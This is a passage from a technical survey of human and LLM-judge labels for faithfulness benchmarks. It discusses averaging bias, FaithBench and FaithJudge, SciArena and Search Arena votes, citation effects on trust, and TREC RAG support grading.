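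On these items, o1 scored 9.4, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.5. Seo and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks follow different conventions for unclear cases. Selection is a simpler explanation for most of the low scores. Every item is in GrayFacts because at least one strong LLM disagreed with its label, so similar LLMs are likely to disagree with it too.

Different standards do matter, though. With a plain prompt, o1 called about 86% of the ambiguous statements supported, but the share fell to about 60% when the prompt included nine worked examples. This suggests that a score on such items mostly measures whether the judge applies the same convention as the annotators. For a pairwise test, it is safer to leave these items out or treat them as ties.

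### Averaging bias

A summary is faithful only if all its sentences are, so its label should equal the lowest verdict on any sentence. Zhang and colleagues suspected that annotators often go by their overall impression instead and forgive a small error in an otherwise accurate summary, which they call averaging bias. For example, if a summary has two supported sentences, scored 1, and one unsupported sentence, scored 0, the minimum is 0 but the mean is 0.67. Such an annotator may well label this summary faithful.

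To test for it, they had five open-weight LLMs, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, rate each sentence separately. They checked whether the whole-summary labels correlated better with the minimum or the mean of these ratings. They excluded items with only one sentence. The correlations in the table are for Qwen3-32B, the most accurate of the five. DiverSumm contains summaries of long texts such as reports and meetings, and AggreFact-Other is the part of LLM-AggreFact that does not come from CNN/DailyMail.

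| Benchmark | Items | Minimum | Mean | Models for which the mean did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| HaluEval (summaries) | 20,000 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 |

If annotators followed the strict rule and the sentence ratings were perfect, the minimum would match the labels exactly, with a correlation of 1. The mean would do worse, but not by much. For summaries of M sentences, each supported with probability p independently of the others, Zhang and colleagues show that its correlation would be

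r = √[M p^(M−1) / (1 + p + … + p^(M−1))].

With three sentences and p = 0.9, r is about 0.95, so the difference to detect is only 0.05, and mistakes in the ratings can easily reverse it. A model that is wrong about 10% of sentences will wrongly flag at least one sentence in 27% of fully supported three-sentence summaries. A single wrong flag lowers the minimum from 1 to 0 but the mean only to 0.67.

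The test is valid only if the ratings are accurate enough. On AggreFact-CNN, this requires the models to be wrong about no more than 17.5% of sentences. One of the authors labelled the sentences of 25 summaries by hand and found error rates of 12% to 16% for the models. But the upper limits of the 95% confidence intervals are between 22% and 26%, so the ratings may have been too inaccurate.

#### Weaknesses in the two uniform results

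The two benchmarks on which all five models favoured the mean are also the least informative about annotators. HaluEval's summary labels are not human judgements. Half of its 20,000 summaries are reference summaries from CNN/DailyMail, which are assumed to be faithful. ChatGPT wrote the other half, with instructions to include plausible errors. The correlations may show that the reference summaries are often unfaithful, but no annotator formed an overall impression of these texts. Pairs from HaluEval would also have an extreme generator confound, because ChatGPT wrote every losing summary and none of the winning ones.

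In AggreFact-Other, the minimum and the mean rarely differ, because they can do so only when a text contains both supported and unsupported sentences. The hand-labelled sample had such a mixture in 4% of its texts, while the models found a mixture in 47%. Automatic splitting had produced many fragments, and the reviewer could not give a clear verdict on 54% of the sentences. For all five models, the maximum of the ratings also correlated with the labels better than the minimum did. Annotators are unlikely to accept a text because one sentence is right, so noise in the ratings explains this result better than averaging does.

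Averaging is also an unlikely explanation for many of the errors in AggreFact-CNN summaries labelled faithful. Of the dataset's 1,017 summaries, 618 come from CLIFF, FRANK and Polytope, whose annotators marked errors in particular words, passages or sentences. A later conversion combined those marks into one label per summary. If a summary from these corpora has an error but a faithful label, the annotators probably missed the error or disagreed about it.

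The small differences on AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm do not rule out averaging either. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the mean beat the minimum by only 0.03 on AggreFact-CNN even when annotators averaged on 60% of the summaries. On DiverSumm, the two tied when annotators averaged on 40%.

#### Manual confirmation

A manual check gives more direct evidence of wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues looked for summaries labelled faithful in which all five models had flagged at least one sentence. They reread the sentences that all five had flagged in up to 25 of these summaries per benchmark.

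| Benchmark | Faithful summaries flagged | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

The confirmed errors include invented details, wrong attributions and website navigation text that ended up in a summary. The check shows that some "faithful" labels are wrong but not why, because an annotator would leave the same label after overlooking an error as after noticing and tolerating it.

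The five models probably missed other errors. On AggreFact-CNN they found both supported and unsupported sentences in only 14% of summaries, compared with 28% in the hand-labelled sample. Because all five had to agree, a mistake by the weakest model was also enough to leave a wrong label unflagged. This may be why the check flagged only 2% of the faithful labels on AggreFact-CNN, while GPT-4's disagreements with the labels had alone exposed errors in 6% to 7% of a similar set.

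The same pattern appeared within single sentences. Zhang and colleagues split sentences into separate claims in two more datasets, MSumBench and TofuEval, which is part of LLM-AggreFact. The mean claim rating beat the minimum for all five models on both datasets. Annotators had passed one sentence in which only the number of a council resolution was wrong. But the reviewer confirmed only 4 of 10 flagged sentences in TofuEval and 5 of 10 in MSumBench, so the models were often too strict at this level of detail.

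If annotators do average, the effect on derived pairs depends on what the judge has to decide. On a test of whether a summary is fully faithful, a judge would be marked wrong for noticing an error that the annotator forgave. A judge that notices the error can still choose correctly between two summaries if, as in ContextualJudgeBench, the more faithful one can win without being fully faithful.

This can fail when the summaries differ in length. Suppose an eight-sentence summary has two unsupported sentences, and a two-sentence summary of the same document has one. Their means are 0.75 and 0.5, so an annotator who averages might pass the longer summary and fail the shorter one. The derived pair would then favour the longer summary, although it has twice as many errors. A judge that counts unsupported statements would choose the shorter summary and be marked wrong. Builders can prevent this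 by pairing summaries of similar length and by telling the judge whether to compare the number or the proportion of errors.

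## FaithBench and FaithJudge: human labels placed in the judge's prompt

Most of the labels described so far become yes-or-no verdicts used to score judges. The software company Vectara has worked on two alternatives. FaithBench grades hallucinations by how objectionable they are, and FaithJudge puts human labels into the judge's prompt as worked examples.

### 750 summaries that detectors disputed

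For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) started from a public Vectara leaderboard that already had summaries of the same passages by dozens of models. They chose ten models from eight families, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. All but GPT-3.5-Turbo are newer than RAGTruth's original generators. They ran five automatic detectors on the summaries and kept passages where the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. They then removed noisy passages and some that needed specialist sports knowledge, which left 75 passages and 750 summaries. The passages are short, and half are between 106 and 380 words.

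The 11 annotators were graduate students and machine learning engineers, and about half had published research on hallucination. Two or three of them read each summary, highlighted suspect spans, explained their objections and gave each span one of three grades:

- **Unwanted:** the passage contradicts the statement, or the statement is neither supported nor true.
- **Benign:** the passage does not support the statement, but world knowledge, common sense or reasoning does, and a reader would accept it.
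- **Questionable:** people may disagree about whether it is a hallucination at all.

In the Eiffel Tower example, response B's true statement about the builder would be benign, and response C's wrong date would be unwanted. The definitions do not settle every case. Bao and colleagues mention a passage that says water has a smell and a summary that calls water odourless. The summary is unwanted because it contradicts the passage, but it could also be benign because it is true.

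Each summary takes the grade of its worst span, ranked from worst to best as unwanted, questionable, benign and consistent. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.749 for telling unwanted from consistent summaries. It fell to 0.679 with benign added as a third class, and to 0.582 with questionable as the third class and benign merged with consistent. These scores were calculated after the annotators had discussed their disagreements. In the first round, when they worked independently, alpha was sometimes as low as 0, so the published figures overstate how closely two people grading alone would agree.

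The final grade also depends on how one combines the annotators' grades. Bao and colleagues used the worst grade any annotator gave, while the FaithJudge study used the worst grade a majority gave. The counts below come from the published rates and results.

| Rule | Unwanted | Questionable | Benign | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst grade from any annotator | 424 | 77 | 74 | 175 |
| Worst grade from a majority | 396 | 67 | 84 | 203 |

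### The effect of choosing disputed cases

By the first rule, 40% of GPT-4o's summaries contain an unwanted hallucination, the lowest rate of the ten models. These rates depend on the source passages and do not describe ordinary use. When FaithJudge later scored new summaries by GPT-4o, it flagged 40.3% of those based on FaithBench's passages but 10.0% of those based on news articles from RAGTruth. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figures were 44.4% and 8.7%. Even the lower rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the RAGTruth sample includes only sources for which at least one of the original responses was marked as containing a hallucination.

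The selection also lowers detectors' scores. Suppose two detectors each judge 80% of summaries correctly and make independent errors. They disagree on 32% of summaries, and each is right on half of those. Both would therefore score 50% on a benchmark made only of the disputed summaries. The benchmark would also leave out the hardest cases, the 4% of summaries that both detectors get wrong.

This handicap applies most directly to the detectors that did the selecting. But other detectors did badly on FaithBench too, as these balanced accuracies from *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* show:

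| Detector | Helped select passages | RAGTruth summaries | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 85.1% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini-high | No | 83.2% | 63.3% |
| MiniCheck (7B) | No | 79.4% | 55.7% |

The two LLMs used the same prompt. All three detectors lost 20 to 24 points, so the summaries seem difficult in general, although detectors with similar training may share the selectors' weaknesses.

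### How FaithJudge works

FaithJudge uses the fact that each source already has several labelled responses:

1. The prompt gives the judge the source and the labelled responses to it. Each comes with the highlighted spans, their grades, any related source text and the annotators' notes.
2. The prompt adds a new response to the same source.
3. The judge decides whether the new response is consistent with the source.

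To test the method on FaithBench, the team treated each summary in turn as the new one and showed the judge the other nine. They scored only the 599 summaries whose majority label was unwanted or consistent.

The *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* poster includes a Grok-3 summary of a source about a chemical plant. The source describes one of the plant's products as "reportedly carcinogenic", but the summary dropped "reportedly". FaithJudge flagged this omission. It also flagged the summary's statement that the plant had moved from Xiamen, because in the source the plant was only "slated for" that city before protests led the government to relocate it.

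The table compares each judge's balanced accuracy on FaithBench with its best result from three prompts that contain no labelled examples.

| Judge | Best without examples | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 68.8% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.9% | 71.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.9% | 60.8% |

The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting, also had a macro F1 of 82.1%. A vote combining o3-mini with GPT-4o and the two larger open-weight models had a lower balanced accuracy (80.2%) than o3-mini alone. The examples did not improve Llama-3.1-8B's results, perhaps because the prompt was too long for a small model to use well, though the similarly small Qwen model gained 14 points.

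Much of o3-mini-high's gain came from flagging more summaries. Its results without examples imply that it caught about 44% of unwanted summaries and passed about 94% of consistent ones. With examples, it caught 81% and passed 87%. A standard statistical model assumes that the judge's underlying scores for faithful and unfaithful summaries follow two bell curves of equal width. Under that model, the judge would reach about 76% without examples if it used the best threshold for flagging. By that rough estimate, about half of the 15-point gain came from a better threshold and half from telling the summaries apart better.

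### Missed hallucinations and wrong labels

FaithJudge still misses hallucinations more often than it raises false alarms. It passed 74 of the 396 unwanted summaries and flagged 27 of the 203 consistent ones. So 30% of the summaries it passed on this set contained an unwanted hallucination. The share would be lower in ordinary use, where unfaithful summaries are less common.

The headline score also depends on leaving out the 151 summaries graded questionable or benign. The judge flagged 38 of the 67 questionable summaries and 34 of the 84 benign ones. If questionable counts as unfaithful and benign as faithful, as in Bao and colleagues' tests, balanced accuracy is 78.2%. If both count as unfaithful, it is 79.4%. When the team asked for a three-way verdict that included benign as a class, the judge labelled only 10 of the 84 benign summaries correctly, so FaithJudge gives only yes-or-no verdicts.

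Some of the apparent mistakes may be annotator errors. The FaithJudge team noticed wrong annotations in FaithBench but did not count them. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, give four examples of labels they dispute. In the clearest example, the source says that five holes-in-one in a day equalled a golf record, but the summary attributes the record to one player's two holes-in-one. One of the four annotators graded this "benign" and two graded it "questionable", although it is wrong. Another example is less convincing. The source says Turkey insisted that a jet had ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", and the summary changes this to Syrian airspace. Ding and colleagues call this ambiguous, but the annotators unanimously graded it "unwanted", which seems right because "its airspace" naturally means Turkey's.

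Ding and colleagues replaced the benign grade with "Out-Dependent", for sentences that follow from the document plus outside knowledge. Annotators had to cite a reliable web page that supplied the knowledge, which is easier to check than whether a reader would welcome an addition. Two graduate students relabelled FaithBench documents this way, with added summaries by newer models, and covered 2,044 sentences in total. About 8% were Out-Dependent and 14% unfaithful.

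The annotators' labels also cast doubt on part of FaithJudge's verdict about the chemical plant. In another summary of that article, they accepted the statement that the plant had moved from Xiamen, as long as the date in the sentence referred to the protests and not the move. FaithJudge labelled the same statement a hallucination. The annotators' labels do not undermine its other criticism, that the summary left out "reportedly".

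### Labels for the same source

Labelled examples can help a judge in two ways. They show how strict the annotators were, which would apply to any document, and they show where models went wrong on this document. If the new response repeats a mistake from one of the examples, the judge only has to recognise it. The published tests always used examples from the same source document, so they cannot separate the two effects. A useful comparison would give the judge nine labelled summaries of a different article.

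On RAGTruth, with o3-mini-high as the judge, FaithJudge raised balanced accuracy over a prompt without examples by 3.8 points on question answering, 4.6 on summaries and 10.0 on data-to-text writing. RAGTruth's annotators treated an empty field in a business record as unknown, a convention that a judge could learn from labelled overviews of any business. Some of the data-to-text gain may therefore be possible without labels for the same source.

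As the team added more examples, the judge caught more unwanted summaries and passed only slightly fewer consistent ones. If a new document has only one or two labelled responses, the gain would probably be smaller than in the published results, and FaithJudge cannot be used on a document with none.

The method therefore suits comparisons of many new models on a fixed set of sources, where the labelling has to be done only once. It does not suit a live RAG system that retrieves different passages for every question. Larger sets of sources also need much more labelling. Vectara's newer main leaderboard, which relies on the company's own detector, HHEM, has more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens. Ten labelled summaries per article would mean over 77,000 in total, about 100 times as many as in FaithBench.

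Examples from the same source can also pass on the annotators' mistakes. In another of Ding and colleagues' examples, every annotator accepted a summary that dated a Booker Prize shortlist to 2014, although the passage said only that it was the prize's 46th year. If other summaries of the passage gave the year and the annotators accepted them, these examples would lead FaithJudge to accept the year too, and its answer would count as correct. A judge that flagged the year without seeing the examples would be marked wrong. The 84% therefore measures how well FaithJudge reproduces these annotators' standards, and is not directly comparable with the score of a judge that sees only the source.

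### Turning the grades into pairs

FaithBench contains no direct preferences, but its ten summaries per passage give 3,375 possible pairs in total. A benchmark builder could drop the questionable and benign summaries, or keep them and rank all four grades by severity. The estimates below use the majority grades and assume they are spread randomly over the passages. Unwanted summaries probably cluster on hard passages, which would leave fewer pairs with a winner than estimated.

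| Grades in the pair | Estimated pairs | Dropping the disputed grades | Ranking by severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent, unwanted | 970 | Consistent wins | Consistent wins |
| Benign, unwanted | 400 | Removed | Benign wins |
| Questionable, unwanted | 320 | Removed | Questionable wins |
| Consistent, benign | 200 | Removed | Consistent wins |
| Consistent, questionable | 160 | Removed | Consistent wins |
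| Benign, questionable | 70 | Removed | Benign wins |
| Same grade | 1,250 | Tie or removed | Tie |

Dropping the disputed grades removes a fifth of the summaries but more than half of the pairs with a winner. The remaining pairs have the most reliable labels, but they no longer test whether a judge detects true information that a summary adds. They also exclude clear errors that annotators graded too leniently, such as the golf record.

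Ranking by severity keeps these cases but mixes faithfulness with other criteria. A benign statement is definitely unsupported by the passage, while a questionable one may be supported, so a strict test of faithfulness should not rank a benign summary above a questionable one. A benign summary that ranks above an unwanted one may be more truthful without being more faithful. A judge could get such a pair right from its own knowledge, without reading the passage.

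A summary graded benign should therefore count as an error when the test measures faithfulness, but not when it measures factuality. Valjakka and colleagues, whose target was factual correctness, found that a faithfulness-style judge wrongly flagged 52.9% of correct answers, and 23.2% after they removed elaborations from the answers. For faithfulness pairs, a reasonable compromise is to drop questionable summaries, prefer consistent ones to benign ones, and treat benign and unwanted ones as tied.

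Ding and colleagues tried a severity ranking on their own labels. Their ranking loss is the share of sentence pairs with different grades that a detector puts in the wrong order, counting each tie as half an error. Guessing gives a loss of 50%, and the best detector, GPT-5 with access to the annotators' web pages, had a loss of 32.6%. However, the detectors gave only binary verdicts, so even a perfect one would tie on many pairs. Its loss would be about 18%, based on the published shares of each grade. In nearly 30% of the pairs, both sentences are faithful, but the document states one outright and only implies the other. A finer scale can thus penalise a judge for missing distinctions that users may not care about.

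The generator confound described for RAGTruth is weaker in FaithBench but still present. Under the any-annotator rule, 30 of GPT-4o's 75 summaries are unwanted, compared with 55 of Qwen2.5-7B's. If the two models' errors are independent, about 41 passages would have exactly one unwanted summary. GPT-4o would have the better summary on about 33 of these, or 80%, compared with 95% for GPT-4 in the RAGTruth example.

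### The leaderboard in 2026

The FaithJudge leaderboard appears to have no published results for models from 2026. Vectara's *FaithJudge Hallucinations Benchmark* (2025) lists 46 models as of July 2025, with o3-mini-high as the judge. Each model responded to 511 sources from FaithBench and RAGTruth. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest hallucination rate at 6.26%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 6.65%, a difference of two responses. The November 2025 poster lists the same top two models with the same rates.

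The ranking of models is more dependable than the rates at which judges flag their responses. Of the same 511 responses by Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash itself flagged 31, o3-mini-high flagged 52 and Llama 4 Maverick flagged 71. But all three judges ranked Llama 4 Maverick last among the three models, and o3-mini-high ranked Gemini's responses above its own.

Vectara's main leaderboard has remained active and was updated in May 2026, according to DEV.co's *hallucination leaderboard*. It covers far more material, but the evidence on its detector's rankings is mixed. The FaithJudge team compared rankings of FaithBench's ten models with the ranking from human labels. The older version of the main leaderboard reversed 16 of the 45 pairs of models, while FaithJudge reversed only 6. But in Bao and colleagues' results, the main leaderboard reverses only 5 pairs when all three grades count as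 hallucinations. The leaderboard's scores may have changed between the two studies, which also combined the annotators' grades differently. With only ten models, many with similar scores, either difference could reverse several pairs.

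## SciArena and Search Arena: user votes on answers with citations

On SciArena and Search Arena, users asked their own questions, and two unnamed models answered with citations. Users then voted for the answer they preferred, declared a tie, or marked both answers as bad. Neither site set criteria for these votes, whereas most of the labels described so far come from annotators who followed written instructions.

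### SciArena: researchers compare answers drawn from the same papers

The SciArena site (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) answered questions about scientific literature. For each question, it retrieved 30 extracts from research papers and gave the same extracts to two randomly chosen models.

The main voters were 102 researchers in engineering, natural sciences, healthcare, and the humanities and social sciences. All were PhD or other graduate students with at least two peer-reviewed publications, and all received an hour of training. The public could also vote. The site hid the models' names until after the vote, removed bold text and bullet points, and put all citations in one style. A statistical check excluded users whose votes looked abnormal compared with earlier votes.

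By January 2026, the site had 20,832 votes on 47 models. About 89% of the votes named a winner, 8% were ties, and 3% marked both answers as bad. A second researcher from a similar field rejudged 400 pairs and agreed with the original vote 82% of the time. Researchers who rejudged their own pairs after at least two weeks agreed with themselves 94% of the time, so their preferences were stable even when a colleague disagreed.

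The check on public votes was weaker. Three members of the team reviewed 133 votes and judged 74% clearly reasonable, 17% debatable and 9% wrong. The reviewers apparently saw each vote before assessing it, which makes agreement more likely than if they had chosen independently.

Ai2, the research institute that hosted SciArena, retired the site on 15 July 2026. An update to its *SciArena* (2025) announcement reports 3,919 votes by 1,693 users, presumably the public votes alone, and 985 written reasons. Citation quality was the most common reason (23.4%), followed by completeness and depth (19.1%). Ai2's description of citation quality covers whether a cited paper exists, is relevant, reports original research and can be looked up, but not whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Only 5.0% of the reasons concerned factual accuracy. The LFQA experts mentioned accuracy far more often,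 but they had to explain every choice, while comments on SciArena were optional.

### SciArena-Eval: predicting the votes

Zhao and colleagues built a judge benchmark, SciArena-Eval, from some of the votes. It has 2,000 pairs, 500 from each of the four disciplines, and excludes ties. The winning answer comes first in half of the pairs. The judge receives the question and the two answers but not the paper extracts, so it cannot check whether the sources support either answer.

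The best judge, OpenAI's o3, agreed with the votes on 65.1% of pairs, followed by o4-mini with 64.8% and GPT-5 with 63.2%. Llama-4-Maverick came last with 57.5%. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

A perfect score is unattainable because researchers agreed with each other only 82% of the time. The generator confound described for RAGTruth also raises the baseline above 50%. For example, the site's ratings imply that o3 should win about 86% of its comparisons with Llama-4-Scout. If models were paired at random, in proportion to their number of comparisons, always choosing the answer by the higher-rated model would match roughly 62% of the votes with a winner. A judge that recognised the models and knew their ratings could therefore do almost as well as o3 does as a judge, without assessing the answers.

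### Search Arena: what moves the public's votes

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected votes from a much broader group through a tab within Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chat models. Between March and May 2025, 11,650 users in 136 countries held 24,069 conversations with models that could search the web, and cast 12,652 votes. The 13 models, from Perplexity, Google and OpenAI, each ran their own searches, so the two answers in a pair usually draw on different web pages.

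Both teams analysed the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a rating and can also estimate the effect of a feature such as length. If P is the probability that answer A beats answer B, then

log[P / (1 − P)] = rating of A − rating of B + γz,

where z is the scaled difference in the feature between the two answers and γ is its estimated effect. If the models have equal ratings and A is one unit ahead in number of citations, a γ of 0.209 means that A wins about 55% of the time.

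| Feature | γ in Search Arena | γ in SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Citations that do not support it | 0.27 | −0.154 |

The last row matters most for faithfulness. On Search Arena, irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting citations were. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect, and the 0.27 excludes them. On SciArena, irrelevant and contradicting citations, counted together, were associated with losing. Researchers reading about their own field may be better at spotting bad citations, but the two studies also used different sources and methods.

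The labels behind the last two rows come from models. For Search Arena, Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers in about 780 conversations into claims and compared each claim with the page it cited. People validated only a subset. Some of the "irrelevant" cases were borderline, such as an inference that departed slightly from the page, and a voter could easily accept them. Answers with more claims are also usually longer and have more citations of every kind, so both coefficients may partly reflect length or detail. Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational.

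*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) later examined 12,249 of the SciArena votes, controlling for length, content, the variety of cited sources and the models that wrote the answers. With these controls, more citations made an answer less likely to win, by 3.5 percentage points per standard deviation, while more varied sources made it 1.8 points more likely to win. The small positive effect that Zhao and colleagues found may therefore reflect other differences between the answers. The effect of citations may also depend on the type of question. *OmniScientist* (2025), which analyses votes from another science site, reports that users there consistently preferred literature reviews with more citations.

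Hou and colleagues also gave four LLM judges the SciArena pairs, but not the cited papers. All four favoured varied sources more strongly than people did. Skywork-Critic-70B, the top model on RAG-RewardBench, was 12.8 points less likely to choose an answer for each standard deviation increase in its number of citations. The judges could not check the citations, so they were responding to how the citations looked on the page.

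### Random citations and assertive wording

Experiments provide better evidence of cause and effect. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated how much they trusted the answers. The team randomly assigned them to see zero, one or five citations. Some of those who saw citations got web pages found by searching for the answer's text, while others got random pages from earlier participants' questions.

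Citations raised trust even when they were random, though less than relevant citations did. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (about 10%). The experiment measured trust in single answers, so it does not measure how often a random citation would change a vote between two answers.

Wording can also hide errors from people who are looking for them. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five models summarise news, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound cautious and uncertain, or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google and mark errors, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller sample. "Inconsistency" in the table means misrepresenting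 information from the request, which is close to unfaithfulness. The figures exclude refusals.

| Style | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: authors | Inconsistency: crowdworkers | Inconsistency: authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Crowdworkers reported factual errors at more than half the authors' rate in cautious outputs, but at less than a tenth of the authors' rate in assertive ones. The pattern was similar for inconsistency. The authors' percentages correspond to about 6 factual errors in 48 cautious outputs and 14 in 57 assertive ones, so it is uncertain whether assertive outputs contained more errors. But there is no sign that they contained fewer, even though crowdworkers noticed fewer.

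In a separate part of the study, different crowdworkers rated overall quality by whatever criteria they thought important. Factual errors and inconsistency lowered these ratings much less than refusals did. Assertive answers also tended to be rated higher (a correlation of 0.68), though Hosking and colleagues note that good answers may come across as more assertive.

### What votes capture that imposed criteria miss

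A vote therefore shows which answer someone preferred, but it is weak evidence that the sources support that answer. This is true even in SciArena, where voters did favour supporting citations. By the formula above, an answer that is one unit ahead in supporting citations wins about 54% of otherwise even contests, so a benchmark that labelled the winner as the better-supported answer would be wrong on nearly half of such pairs.

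The argument for using votes is that they show what people want from a system when nobody tells them what to value. On Search Arena, only 19.3% of requests were simple factual lookups. The others included requests for analysis, recommendations and practical guidance, which test sets made of short factual questions do not cover. Miroyan and colleagues also argue that the person who asked is the right judge, because only that person knows the purpose of the question. In their check, three experts agreed with users on 68% of 100 sampled votes, excluding ties. Miroyan and colleagues had expected some disagreement, because the votes are subjective and many requests have no single correct answer.

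The votes suggest that people adjust their criteria to the question. The effect of length was less than half as large for factual lookups (0.156) as for all requests. In one example, a user asking about sports news chose an answer that cited a news outlet with more recent information over one that cited Wikipedia. An annotator checking faithfulness could have passed both answers and missed this difference.

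People can also notice better information when no citations are visible. Miroyan and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search on Chatbot Arena's ordinary chat tab, with citations hidden. Overall, the version with search won 143 votes, the version without search won 156, and 245 were ties. But users significantly preferred the version with search on factual lookups.

This defence applies less to SciArena, where the 102 recruited researchers cast at least 13,000 of the votes. It also supports votes only as a measure of preference, because a user who knows exactly what a question was for may still not know what the cited page contains.

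### Adding a label for support

To test faithfulness with these answers, a benchmark builder needs a separate label for each claim that records whether the cited source supports it, contradicts it or does neither. The annotator has to read the source and should not see the vote. The builder also needs a rule for claims without citations, and a saved copy of each source as the model saw it, because web pages change.

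SciArena is easier to label in this way because both models received the same 30 extracts. On Search Arena, annotators have to check each answer against its own pages, and an answer can be faithful to a page that is wrong.

Suppose answer A makes ten cited claims, six of which the sources support, and answer B makes five, all supported. A user votes for A because it covers more. The vote should stay unchanged, and the new label should name B as more faithful. Testing an LLM judge on this pair would require giving it the sources and specifying whether it should predict the vote or the new label. Pairs like this are especially useful because a judge that only predicts which answer users prefer will pick the less faithful one.

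Asking voters whether the sources support an answer is unlikely to be enough. *LitReview Arena* (2026), which turns experts' votes on literature reviews into a fixed dataset, does at least record a separate outcome for each criterion. But voters' opinions on support are weak evidence if they have not opened the sources, and participants in the trust experiment rarely did.

Arena, which now runs Search Arena, has added a factuality label to about 40,000 of the site's comparisons. Software extracts the claims that can be checked on the web, and search agents estimate the probability that each is true. The answer with the higher average probability is labelled more factual. Across models, factuality scores correlate only weakly with scores from votes, so the label adds information that the votes lack. But it measures factuality, not faithfulness, so a true claim scores well even if the page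 cited for it doesn't cover the subject.

Checking support by hand for 500 pairs of answers would require almost 10,000 checks, since Arena found nearly ten checkable claims per answer on Search Arena. A model could do the first pass, with people reviewing its disputed verdicts and a random sample of the rest.

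## TREC RAG and Auto-Judge: human judgements collected for reuse

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) collects human judgements of whether a cited passage supports the sentence that cites it, which user votes don't provide. TREC is a yearly evaluation campaign run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is divided into "tracks", and its *Call for Participation* lists seven for 2026. In each track, research groups run their systems on the same questions, called topics, and submit the output. Assessors, who TREC says are usually NIST contractors with a strong background in analysis, then judge the output. Other researchers can reuse the topics, texts and judgements.

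### Grading sentences against cited passages

The RAG track began in 2024 with 301 topics from Bing search logs, such as how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships. Systems used a collection of 113 million web passages to write answers of up to 400 words, with citations for each sentence. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) describes how these citations were graded. The budget covered 45 submissions on 36 topics.

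Assessors gave a sentence "full support" if the cited passage supported all of it, "partial support" if the passage supported only some of it, and "no support" if the passage supported none of it. To cover more topics, they read only the first passage that each sentence cited. A sentence could therefore get a low grade even if its second citation fully supported it.

The grades count as 1, 0.5 and 0. Weighted precision averages them over the sentences that have a citation, and weighted recall averages them over all sentences, counting those without a citation as 0. If an answer has one fully supported sentence, one partially supported sentence and one without a citation, its precision is 1.5/2 = 0.75 and its recall is 1.5/3 = 0.5.

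A benchmark builder could derive up to 990 pairs from the 45 answers to each topic, but which answer wins a pair may depend on the measure. For example, one submission averaged 0.70 for precision and 0.45 for recall, while another averaged 0.65 on both.

### Showing assessors the model's label

GPT-4o graded the same sentences. The assessors worked from scratch on 22 topics, and on the other 14 they saw GPT-4o's label and could change it. The kappas below are calculated from the published counts.

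| | From scratch | Editing GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences graded | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Same grade as GPT-4o | 56% | 72% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| "No support" from assessors | 35% | 31% |
| "No support" from GPT-4o | 18% | 19% |

An assessor who is unsure can leave GPT-4o's label as it is, which counts as agreement, so the higher match rate on the 14 topics is not evidence that GPT-4o was more accurate there. The same 16-point increase would result if assessors had accepted GPT-4o's label in over a third of the 44% of cases where they would otherwise have chosen a different one. Some of those changes may have been improvements, because an assessor who sees a label may notice support they had overlooked. But the final labels are not independent of GPT-4o, so they are a poor test of it. UniSumEval's workers also agreed more once they saw a model's verdict.

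Assessors who saw GPT-4o's label still sometimes overruled it. They graded "no support" and GPT-4o graded "full support" for 6.3% of sentences, compared with 5.9% when assessors graded from scratch. Thakur and colleagues infer that assessors tended to accept the label unless it was obviously wrong. But the two conditions used different topics, which may explain part of the 16-point gap. Randomly assigning assessors to grade the same sentences with or without the label would separate its effect from that of the topics.

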